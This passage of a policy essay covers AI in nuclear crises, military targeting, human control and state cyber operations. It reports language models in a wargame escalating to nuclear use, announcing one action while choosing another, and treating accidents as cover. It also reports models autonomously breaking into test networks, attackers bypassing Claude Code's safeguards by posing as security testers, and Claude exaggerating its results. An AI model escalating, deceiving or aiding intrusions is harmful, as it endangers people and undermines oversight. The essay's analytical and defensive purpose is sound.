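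To make a first strike safe, an attacker has to find all of its rival's missile submarines at once. Suppose the rival has four at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of locating each, independently of the others. The chance of locating all four is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. In the other 34% of cases at least one submarine escapes, and it may carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. To be 99% sure of finding all four, the attacker would need about a 99.75% chance of finding each. It would also have to destroy them before any captain could fire. Better software alone is unlikely to achieve this, because it can only analyse what sensors pick up, and the ocean is very large.

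The same 66% means a two-thirds chance of losing its whole deterrent for the country with the submarines, and a one-third chance of destruction for its rival. Each may find its own risk intolerable. The country with the submarines also doesn't know the true figure and has good reason to assume the worst, so it can begin to fear losing its deterrent years before the rival is able to destroy it.

A government that fears for its deterrent might build more warheads, let submarine captains fire without contact with the capital, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack instead of waiting for the first explosions. The last policy makes false alarms far more dangerous, because officers lose the time they once had to discover the error. A pledge that humans will decide on nuclear use would not prevent any of these steps, because a human would still make every decision. This is Jervis's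 security dilemma again, and the mutual reassurance that Schelling proposed would be harder to give about software than about missiles.

### What models did in simulated nuclear crises

Some evidence on how AI might advise leaders comes from two wargame studies from 2024. Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and that Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

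Payne, of King's College London, ran a larger test of newer models in early 2026. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear superpower. Every pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

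The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw a description of each action but not the value Payne assigned it for scoring. Surrender was worth −95, a return to the starting position 0, the first use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons 450, and a full exchange of strategic weapons, which can destroy the enemy's homeland, 1,000. A side could win by a knockout or by being ahead at the end.

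The table gives the share of appearances in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Threat of strategic strikes (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from very few games. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so Gemini's 7% is one case and GPT-5.2's 14% is two.

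Two of the three all-out attacks in the tournament were accidents. Payne's program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one and told only that model about the accident. GPT-5.2 never chose an all-out attack. It once chose a final nuclear warning and once an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as strictly limited to military targets in the disputed area, and each time an accident turned the choice into an all-out attack. GPT-5.2 had already escalated very far in both cases, and an accident at a low level of escalation would have been much easier to survive.

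The models sometimes treated accidents as opportunities rather than mistakes to explain. In one game, GPT-5.2's written reasoning described its own accident as a chance to seem willing to escalate unpredictably, and Claude's reasoning treated an accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. If governments reasoned like this, they would have little use for a hotline for explaining mistakes.

Nuclear threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions and 18% of those that reached tactical nuclear use. Eight of the 30 available actions were forms of accommodation, from a minimal concession to surrender, but no model chose any of them in roughly 650 moves, even when it was losing badly.

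GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won more often in games with a deadline. It won six of those eight matches, and its median peak on the escalation ladder was 900. In games without a deadline, it lost all four of its matches against the other models, and its median peak was 175, which is nuclear posturing. A defence ministry that tested it only without deadlines would have thought it too cautious. This is probably the most useful result for anyone choosing a decision-support system, because leaders responding to a missile warning also face a deadline. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change.

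The tournament is much weaker evidence about what would happen in a real crisis. The models played leaders, whereas an adviser has to persuade a leader who also hears from generals and diplomats. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so some of the recklessness came from the assigned role. A model trained on decades of writing about nuclear strategy may also be reproducing how strategists and novelists describe a crisis. The tournament had no human players for comparison. History is a poor baseline for a game in which using a nuclear weapon has no real consequences, though Payne relies on it in calling the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison with human experts is a better baseline, but it used older models.

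The tournament can show that a model's restraint in one setting doesn't guarantee restraint in another. To learn how a model's advice affects officials' decisions, researchers would have to put officials into a simulated crisis, give only some of them a model to consult, and compare their decisions. It would matter a lot whether the officials noticed when all of the model's suggestions would escalate the crisis.

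### What nuclear powers have agreed

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden, then US president, and Xi Jinping agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control. Of the steps in the chain above, the agreement covers authorisation but not warning, assessment or advice. It has no means of verification. Neither leader is likely to have wanted a machine to make that decision, so both gave up little by agreeing. The agreement's main value is that each side heard the other commit to it.

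Mexico then proposed a broader text at the United Nations. The resulting General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that contain AI, so it also covers the earlier steps. It urges nuclear powers to publish policies affirming this principle, but it isn't legally binding. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

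None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani summarise several states' explanations. The American, British and French governments objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for these systems, and China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Pakistan thought the text ignored nuclear risks from AI outside command and control, and overlooked how much nuclear powers differ in how they run these systems and what they disclose.

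The Western objection suggests that these governments want to keep the option of using AI in the earlier steps, which needn't mean they want machines to launch missiles. In a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the same three governments had promised human control over actions critical to *informing* a decision on nuclear use, as well as to carrying it out. As worded, this promise goes further than Lima. But none of them has to let anyone check, and a government could claim to keep the promise by having one officer watch a screen.

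Russia's delegate gave different reasons before the committee vote, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate called the text premature because states have no shared definition of AI or of human control, and said that such talks should take place mainly among nuclear powers. The point about definitions is fair, and Mennesson and Harjani, who welcome the resolution, also list the meaning of human control and oversight as an open question. But the lack of shared definitions is an odd reason to put off talks, since states would need talks to agree on them.

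The United States and Russia also opposed a separate resolution on military AI generally, which passed by 167 votes to 5. China neither opposed it nor abstained. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls the nuclear resolution a cautious move, still limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. That resolution put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session, and Mexico has kept pressing the issue. Luna (2026), in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, reports that the Mexican foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, spoke in November of an international initiative to stop AI from making decisions about the use of weapons of mass destruction.

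Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration, which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI. Its four points deal with UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, it repeats the sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The understanding Bessent described on human involvement in military decisions is between Washington and Beijing and doesn't include Russia.

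The declaration promises a dialogue among the three powers on reducing nuclear risks, which is close to the forum Russia had asked for. Warning systems would be an obvious subject, particularly since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. However, Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda.

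## What does human control of military AI have to mean?

The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither country may ever have to make. Armed forces make thousands of decisions about conventional weapons, and frontier models already help with some of them. *Human control* means that a person can actually understand, approve, refuse or stop what an AI system does. An officer who approves a strike without understanding it, or without any practical chance to refuse, doesn't have that control.

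### What armed forces use frontier models for

American use is better known than Chinese use, largely because the US Department of War (the Pentagon) has spent most of 2026 in court against Anthropic, one of its suppliers. The department began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard part of the case. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats a CNBC report that they used it again in the war with Iran.

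The clearest link to target selection is the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sensors and helps staff find and track targets. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had moved from Claude to other models months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT better and find xAI's Grok much faster. His remarks are good evidence that several frontier models now run inside targeting software. His praise is weak evidence of the models' quality, because he was defending a change that his department had forced on those users.

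Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans made the final decisions in that war. The number of recommendations each officer handled in a day, and how many the officer rejected, would be more informative. Such details are hard to get. The Intercept had to sue for the contract records used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

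Use is also uneven. One American official told Vincent that the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, didn't let him build agents or connect a model to his email. He said that with his own Claude subscription at home, he could do in 20 minutes what took him four hours at work.

An autonomous weapon picks and attacks its own targets once someone has activated it, and it doesn't need a frontier model to do so. Some of these weapons use no AI at all, and a small drone usually can't carry a computer big enough to run a frontier model, so it relies on simpler image-recognition software. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon used any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, activists say armed drones that can strike targets independently have already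 appeared in a few conflict zones. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) cautions that public information often doesn't establish how far a human was involved in a particular attack.

There is much less evidence on China. Liao, the Atlantic Council analyst, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. In 2024 researchers from several Chinese institutes, including the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a chatbot for military questions that they had built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Their paper shows interest in such a system but doesn't show that any Chinese unit uses one in operations.

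### Who decides what the models may do

The Pentagon's court case began as a disagreement about a contract. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for all lawful uses. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Michael described a much wider refusal on 20 November 2026, saying that the company's terms of service bar battlefield management and weapons development. The two sides may be describing different documents, since Anthropic's general usage policy forbids weapons development and the restrictions in its last offer were apparently narrower.

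Anthropic opposed autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are unreliable, though Amodei allowed that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. The Pentagon's case was about authority. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, supported it in court, arguing that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. In its view, a supplier that can withhold or alter vital software creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Both arguments have merit. Anthropic is not an elected body, and a commander can't have software refuse an order in the middle of a battle. But whether a model can distinguish an ambulance from a troop carrier is an engineering question, which the developer may be better able to answer than the military.

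In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged both designations, and in August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one and found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by trying to make a public example of it.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department thought the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply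 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law didn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

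Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the company to win a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was apparently still pending at the start of December. The designation still stands, and Michael says the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for war.

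For now, the Pentagon sets the limits on its own use of AI. Congress has passed no law on how the department may use AI models, so the phrase "all lawful purposes" does little to limit that use. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons. The department wrote it and can rewrite it, as long as it notifies Congress within 30 days. A Chinese official who wanted to know how the United States may use AI in a war would have to rely on a document that the secretary of war can amend. Anthropic's two restrictions would not have been a firmer basis for an international promise, because the Pentagon could escape them by changing supplier, as it did.

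### Why a person's approval can be empty

Suppose that targeting software makes 200 recommendations a day and 10% of them are mistakes. Officers review every one and catch 80% of the mistakes, so 4 bad strikes a day get through:

200 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 4

The army then buys software that makes half as many mistakes. The officers come to trust it and catch only 20% of those that remain:

200 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 8

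The number of bad strikes has doubled, even though the software is twice as accurate and a human still approves every strike. If the new software also finds ten times as many targets, human reviewers approve 80 bad strikes each day.

The share of mistakes that reviewers catch is a reasonable measure of how much their approval is worth. Several things can reduce that share, including a lack of time or information. Suppose four officers each work eight hours. They have almost ten minutes for each recommendation if there are 200, but less than one minute if there are 2,000. If they see only the image and confidence score that the software has selected for them, they cannot discover what it missed, however long they look.

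People may also accept a machine's advice even when they have the time and information to question it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.

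The participants who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. An army that tries to fix over-reliance with a short training course may therefore make it worse. However, the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Trained officers might be more careful, or they might be so used to the system that they checked it less.

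One real case suggests that training can weaken human control. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. A British inquiry found that Patriot crews trained to react quickly and to trust the system. If the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace.

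An army could measure how well its officers review the AI's recommendations by slipping in known mistakes and counting how many they reject. The overall rejection rate is less useful, because officers who reject 2% of recommendations might be careless or might be using software that is rarely wrong.

### Four tests for the Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi's understanding of 19 November 2026 is publicly known only from Bessent's descriptions, which differ. In the interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and then, in the same sentence, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said that no major operation should be *launched* without human involvement. The first version covers every decision,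 the second only major actions, and the third perhaps only the start of a major operation.

The Chinese account is vaguer still and doesn't mention military decisions. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua.

The table applies Bessent's first two versions to four situations.

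| Situation | Are humans involved in any military decision? | Is AI kept from autonomy in major actions? | Does a person control the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader approves a two-week air campaign and software picks every target | Unclear: a human decided once | Probably, since a human launched the campaign | Hardly, after the first strikes |
| An officer approves each of several hundred strikes | Yes | Yes | Only if the officer has the time and information to refuse |
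| A ship's missile defence fires automatically | No, unless switching it on counts | Probably, since one interception is minor | Partly: the crew can switch it off |
| A drone loses its radio link and picks a new target | No, unless launching it counts | Probably, since one drone is minor | No |

Neither version works well. The broad one seems to forbid automatic missile defence, which navies have relied on for decades and won't give up. The narrow one permits the drone, which may be the most likely of the four to start a crisis. If an American drone over the South China Sea lost its link and sank a Chinese patrol boat, Beijing would almost certainly treat that as serious, but most people wouldn't call a single drone flight a major military operation.

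Both versions also allow an officer to approve hundreds of strikes without reviewing them. Bessent said "involved", and a person can be involved in a decision without being able to change it.

American policy is more precise than the Shenzhen wording but not always stricter. Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this doesn't require a human to approve each target. A commander can study an area, decide that an autonomous weapon would be lawful and safe there, and let it choose targets by itself. The directive would therefore allow automatic missile defence and could allow much of the software-run campaign. Under the original 2012 text, a drone that normally needs a human to select its targets must not start selecting new ones if it loses its communications link.

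China told UN talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them extremely narrowly. Among other conditions, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn and expand its own functions beyond what humans expected. Few armies would want such a weapon. The ban would not cover a drone with a working off switch, so China could keep its promise in all four situations.

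A more useful pledge would specify the act that worries the other side. For instance, each country could promise that no uncrewed system will fire on the other's crewed ships or aircraft, or on its territory, unless a person has chosen that target using current information. This would cover the drone and most of the air campaign while still allowing a ship to shoot down missiles. Compliance would still be hard to check, because an attack looks much the same from outside whether a person or a machine chose the target.

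### The case against approving every strike

Strict approval is least realistic in missile defence. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it until then. The missile then arrives in about 90 seconds if it travels at 300 metres a second, or 28 seconds at 1,000 metres a second. If twenty of the faster missiles arrive together, a single officer has 1.4 seconds to approve each interception, so a rule requiring individual approval would only lead the officer to approve all twenty without assessing them.

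Requiring approval over a radio link also lets the enemy disarm a drone by jamming the link. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have fitted some drones with software that follows a target through the last part of the flight after the signal is lost. If a human chose the target beforehand, such a drone remains under some human control without a link. A drone that can switch to another target is more worrying.

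Human approval could also lead to more deaths if software were accurate enough. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack. Frightened people make mistakes that software doesn't, and a reviewer can introduce errors by overruling correct advice.

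There is little public evidence that frontier models choose military targets better than trained staff, and recognising a target is only part of the job. The law of war also requires an attacker to take precautions and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A commander would judge a strike on an ammunition truck differently if the truck were beside a school rather than on an empty road. Even a perfect recognition system wouldn't settle how much harm is acceptable, or who should answer for a wrong decision.

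I expect a government to add that its rival won't wait for human approval. Liao's account of the PLA's aims gives Americans some reason to think so, and what has been published about Maven gives Chinese officers some reason to think the same of the United States. But the argument from speed is much stronger for a ship under attack than for an air campaign. Planners choosing tomorrow's targets have hours, and if software cuts the work from six hours to one, they can use some of the saved time for checking. A rule could therefore exempt the interception of incoming missiles without exempting everything else, provided that the exemption applies only to a defined area and the crew can switch the system off.

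### What wider agreements add

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, addresses some of the reasons human approval can be meaningless. It calls for training so that personnel understand a system's limits and don't rely on it too much, and for the ability to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and although more than 50 states have endorsed it, China has not.

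Support from the United States and China has also weakened at the intergovernmental summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Both countries endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but China did not endorse the one from Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. This makes the Shenzhen understanding a little more significant, since the same two governments announced some common ground nine months later. But it may just show that a spoken promise with no agreed wording is easier to make than a written list of principles.

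The talks most likely to produce a binding text concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva that began on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could block the plan.

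The conference instead gave governments two years to produce a text. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the members settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said that states would decide at the end whether the text should be binding, non-binding or a mixture (*Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*). This goes further than the previous decade of discussion because the members now have to draft something, but the states that opposed binding rules have conceded very little.

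The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A ship's missile defence could then remain legal under conditions, but a drone that hunted soldiers by itself would be banned. This approach handles the hard cases better than a general demand for human control.

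Even a strong treaty along these lines might not cover the main military use of frontier models. Software that recommends targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, because the officer formally decides. An army could obey the treaty while its officers approved thousands of recommendations they had no time to read.

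## How does frontier AI change cyber operations between states?

The United States and China have never fought a war in which AI picked the targets, but they regularly accuse each other of hacking. Rules on hacking would therefore restrict what both governments' agencies may be doing now. So far, AI has mostly made these operations faster and cheaper to repeat. In tests, the newest models have also found a way into a well-protected network on their own.

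### Where AI helps an intruder

An intrusion usually has five stages, and an attacker who fails at any of the first four normally gets nothing.

| Stage | What used to hold attackers back | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Study the target | A large organisation has too many systems for a few people to examine | Agents can examine nearly all of them, including forgotten websites and old supplier portals |
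| Get in | Each attempt took somebody's time | Agents can try many known weaknesses at many organisations at once |
| Gain an administrator's powers | The work needed rare expertise | Beginners can attempt it |
| Move to other machines | Every network is different, so people had to work out each step | Agents adjust to what they find and work on several machines in parallel |
| Carry out the purpose | Somebody had to read the stolen files or learn how the equipment worked | A model can sort huge numbers of documents or explain unfamiliar equipment |

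The FBI said in November 2026 that some intruders using an AI hacking tool called ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to gaining administrator privileges in under three hours (Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*). Liz Kendall, the British business secretary, had warned companies in April that the most serious attacks were becoming less dependent on a small number of highly skilled criminals (Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*).

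Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers were scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and ordinary organisations faced only crude automated scans. He says attackers can use AI agents to examine a small supplier as closely as a ministry.

AI agents can also make an operation worthwhile even when it fails against most of its targets. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that a Chinese espionage group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine. In another case, a group that Microsoft links to China tried to enter more than 2,250 organisations through a shared supplier, and investigators found that it had compromised at least 162. Success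 rates of roughly 4% and 7% are good enough when software attacks all the targets at once, though they would not justify weeks of expert work on each one.

### Why the purpose of an intrusion matters

Governments care more about why someone broke into a computer system than how. Nearly all of them practise *espionage*, copying other governments' secrets, and expect others to do the same. In 2015 American officials discovered that intruders had taken government personnel records on more than 20 million people, and suspected China. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said that one had to salute the Chinese for it and that American spies would have done the same. When the US Treasury blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for entering its workstations in December 2024, China called the charge groundless (*Beijing denies involvement in cyber breach at US treasury dept*,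 Profit by Pakistan Today, 2024). The United States investigated and later imposed sanctions on an alleged hacker.

Governments are less tolerant of theft for profit than of spying for national security. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The United States also objects to spying that helps a country's companies compete, although many other governments have never distinguished it so clearly from other spying.

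*Preparation* means getting into a system now to disrupt it later. American authorities say a group called Volt Typhoon entered water-treatment plants and transport systems on China's behalf. A water plant has few secrets worth stealing, so the authorities concluded that the intruders wanted to be able to disrupt it in a crisis. Chinese state media say American politicians and intelligence agencies invented the affair (Global Times' *FBI's new attempt to hype so-called Chinese hacking group slammed by FM*). *Disruption*, such as shutting down a hospital's computers, comes closest to an armed attack, and states tolerate it least.

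The first four stages of an intrusion can look the same whatever its purpose, so a power company that finds an intruder in its network often can't tell a spy from a saboteur. Until recently it had some time to find out, because experts needed a long time to prepare to disrupt specialised equipment. If an AI agent could do the remaining work in hours, the company's government would have to assume sabotage much sooner. But a state confident that it could get in quickly during a crisis would have less reason to establish access to a rival's power grid beforehand.

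### What the tests measured

The best public measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models by having them attack simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* introduced the first network in the table below, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives later results on the first two. The third result, dated 1 December 2026, comes from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

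| Test network | The task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a company, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of it 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and breakers | The first version of Mythos Preview failed; the newer one finished 3 of 10 |
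| Zero Energy | Take over the research systems of a hardened company network with no planted route in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol always failed |

With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Zero Energy result is harder to dismiss as luck. AISI told the models to recover an administrator's credential but gave them no hint about how to reach it. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

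The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run. At $168 a run, an attacker could try 1,000 networks for $168,000, about what one experienced American security engineer costs in a year.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The simulated machines had automatic protection, but no security team watched for alarms or removed the intruder. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Other differences may have made the test harder than a real attack. The network was small, with no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that attackers favor.

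The most important limit on this result is the absence of defenders. An alert night shift could notice something within fifteen hours. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But many organisations have no such team. Haigh also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices his agency commonly finds.

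AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. At the first rate, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in a year, and at the second, to more than an hour and a half. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the faster trend predicted.

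These estimates have become less reliable for the most capable models. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so they can't measure the limit of its ability. AISI also caps the computing power a model can use on each task, so the estimates understate what an attacker with more money could do.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, describes a separate test on real systems. It reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, far more than the 34 that GPT-5.6 Sol solved, but failed the other 62%.

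### What attackers have done with AI

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had found what it believed was the first large cyberattack carried out without much human involvement. It named the attackers GTG-1002 and had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. They got round the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by pretending to do legitimate security tests, and used it against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic said that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions.

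Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted that no independent agency had confirmed who was behind them, and China's embassy called the accusation "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had identified the attackers and which organisations they had attacked. Other researchers complained that the company published no technical traces they could check. The figure of 80–90% is also a poor measure of difficulty, since scanning thousands of addresses is a lot of work but takes little skill. Anthropic admitted that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and had sometimes claimed to hold passwords that didn't work.

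A year later, Anthropic is no longer the only source for the general claim that state hackers use AI agents. ARTEX, a free program meant for authorised security tests, appeared in July 2026. It has no model of its own and works with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and others. Its author withdrew it in October because attackers were abusing it, but copies had already spread. On 25 November Microsoft said that several Chinese and North Korean state groups were using ARTEX, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

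The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed with an alert on 30 November. It had responded to "numerous" incidents involving tools of this kind at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, but gave no figure. MeriTalk quotes the agency's main finding that the tools let attackers work faster and go after more organisations, but do not change their methods or the weaknesses they exploit.

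CISA's finding seems to conflict with Zero Energy, where the models devised new techniques. The likely explanation is that most attackers use cheaper, weaker models than Astra and still find enough known weaknesses that they don't need new techniques. If so, the alert describes the attacks of late 2026 accurately but is a poor guide to what the same attackers could do with a stronger model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* summarises a November report in which Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. For now, according to Google's report, attackers give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces.

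### How the capability spreads

In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models capable of serious hacking would be widely available within months (The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*). Weaker states and criminals could get them in three ways.

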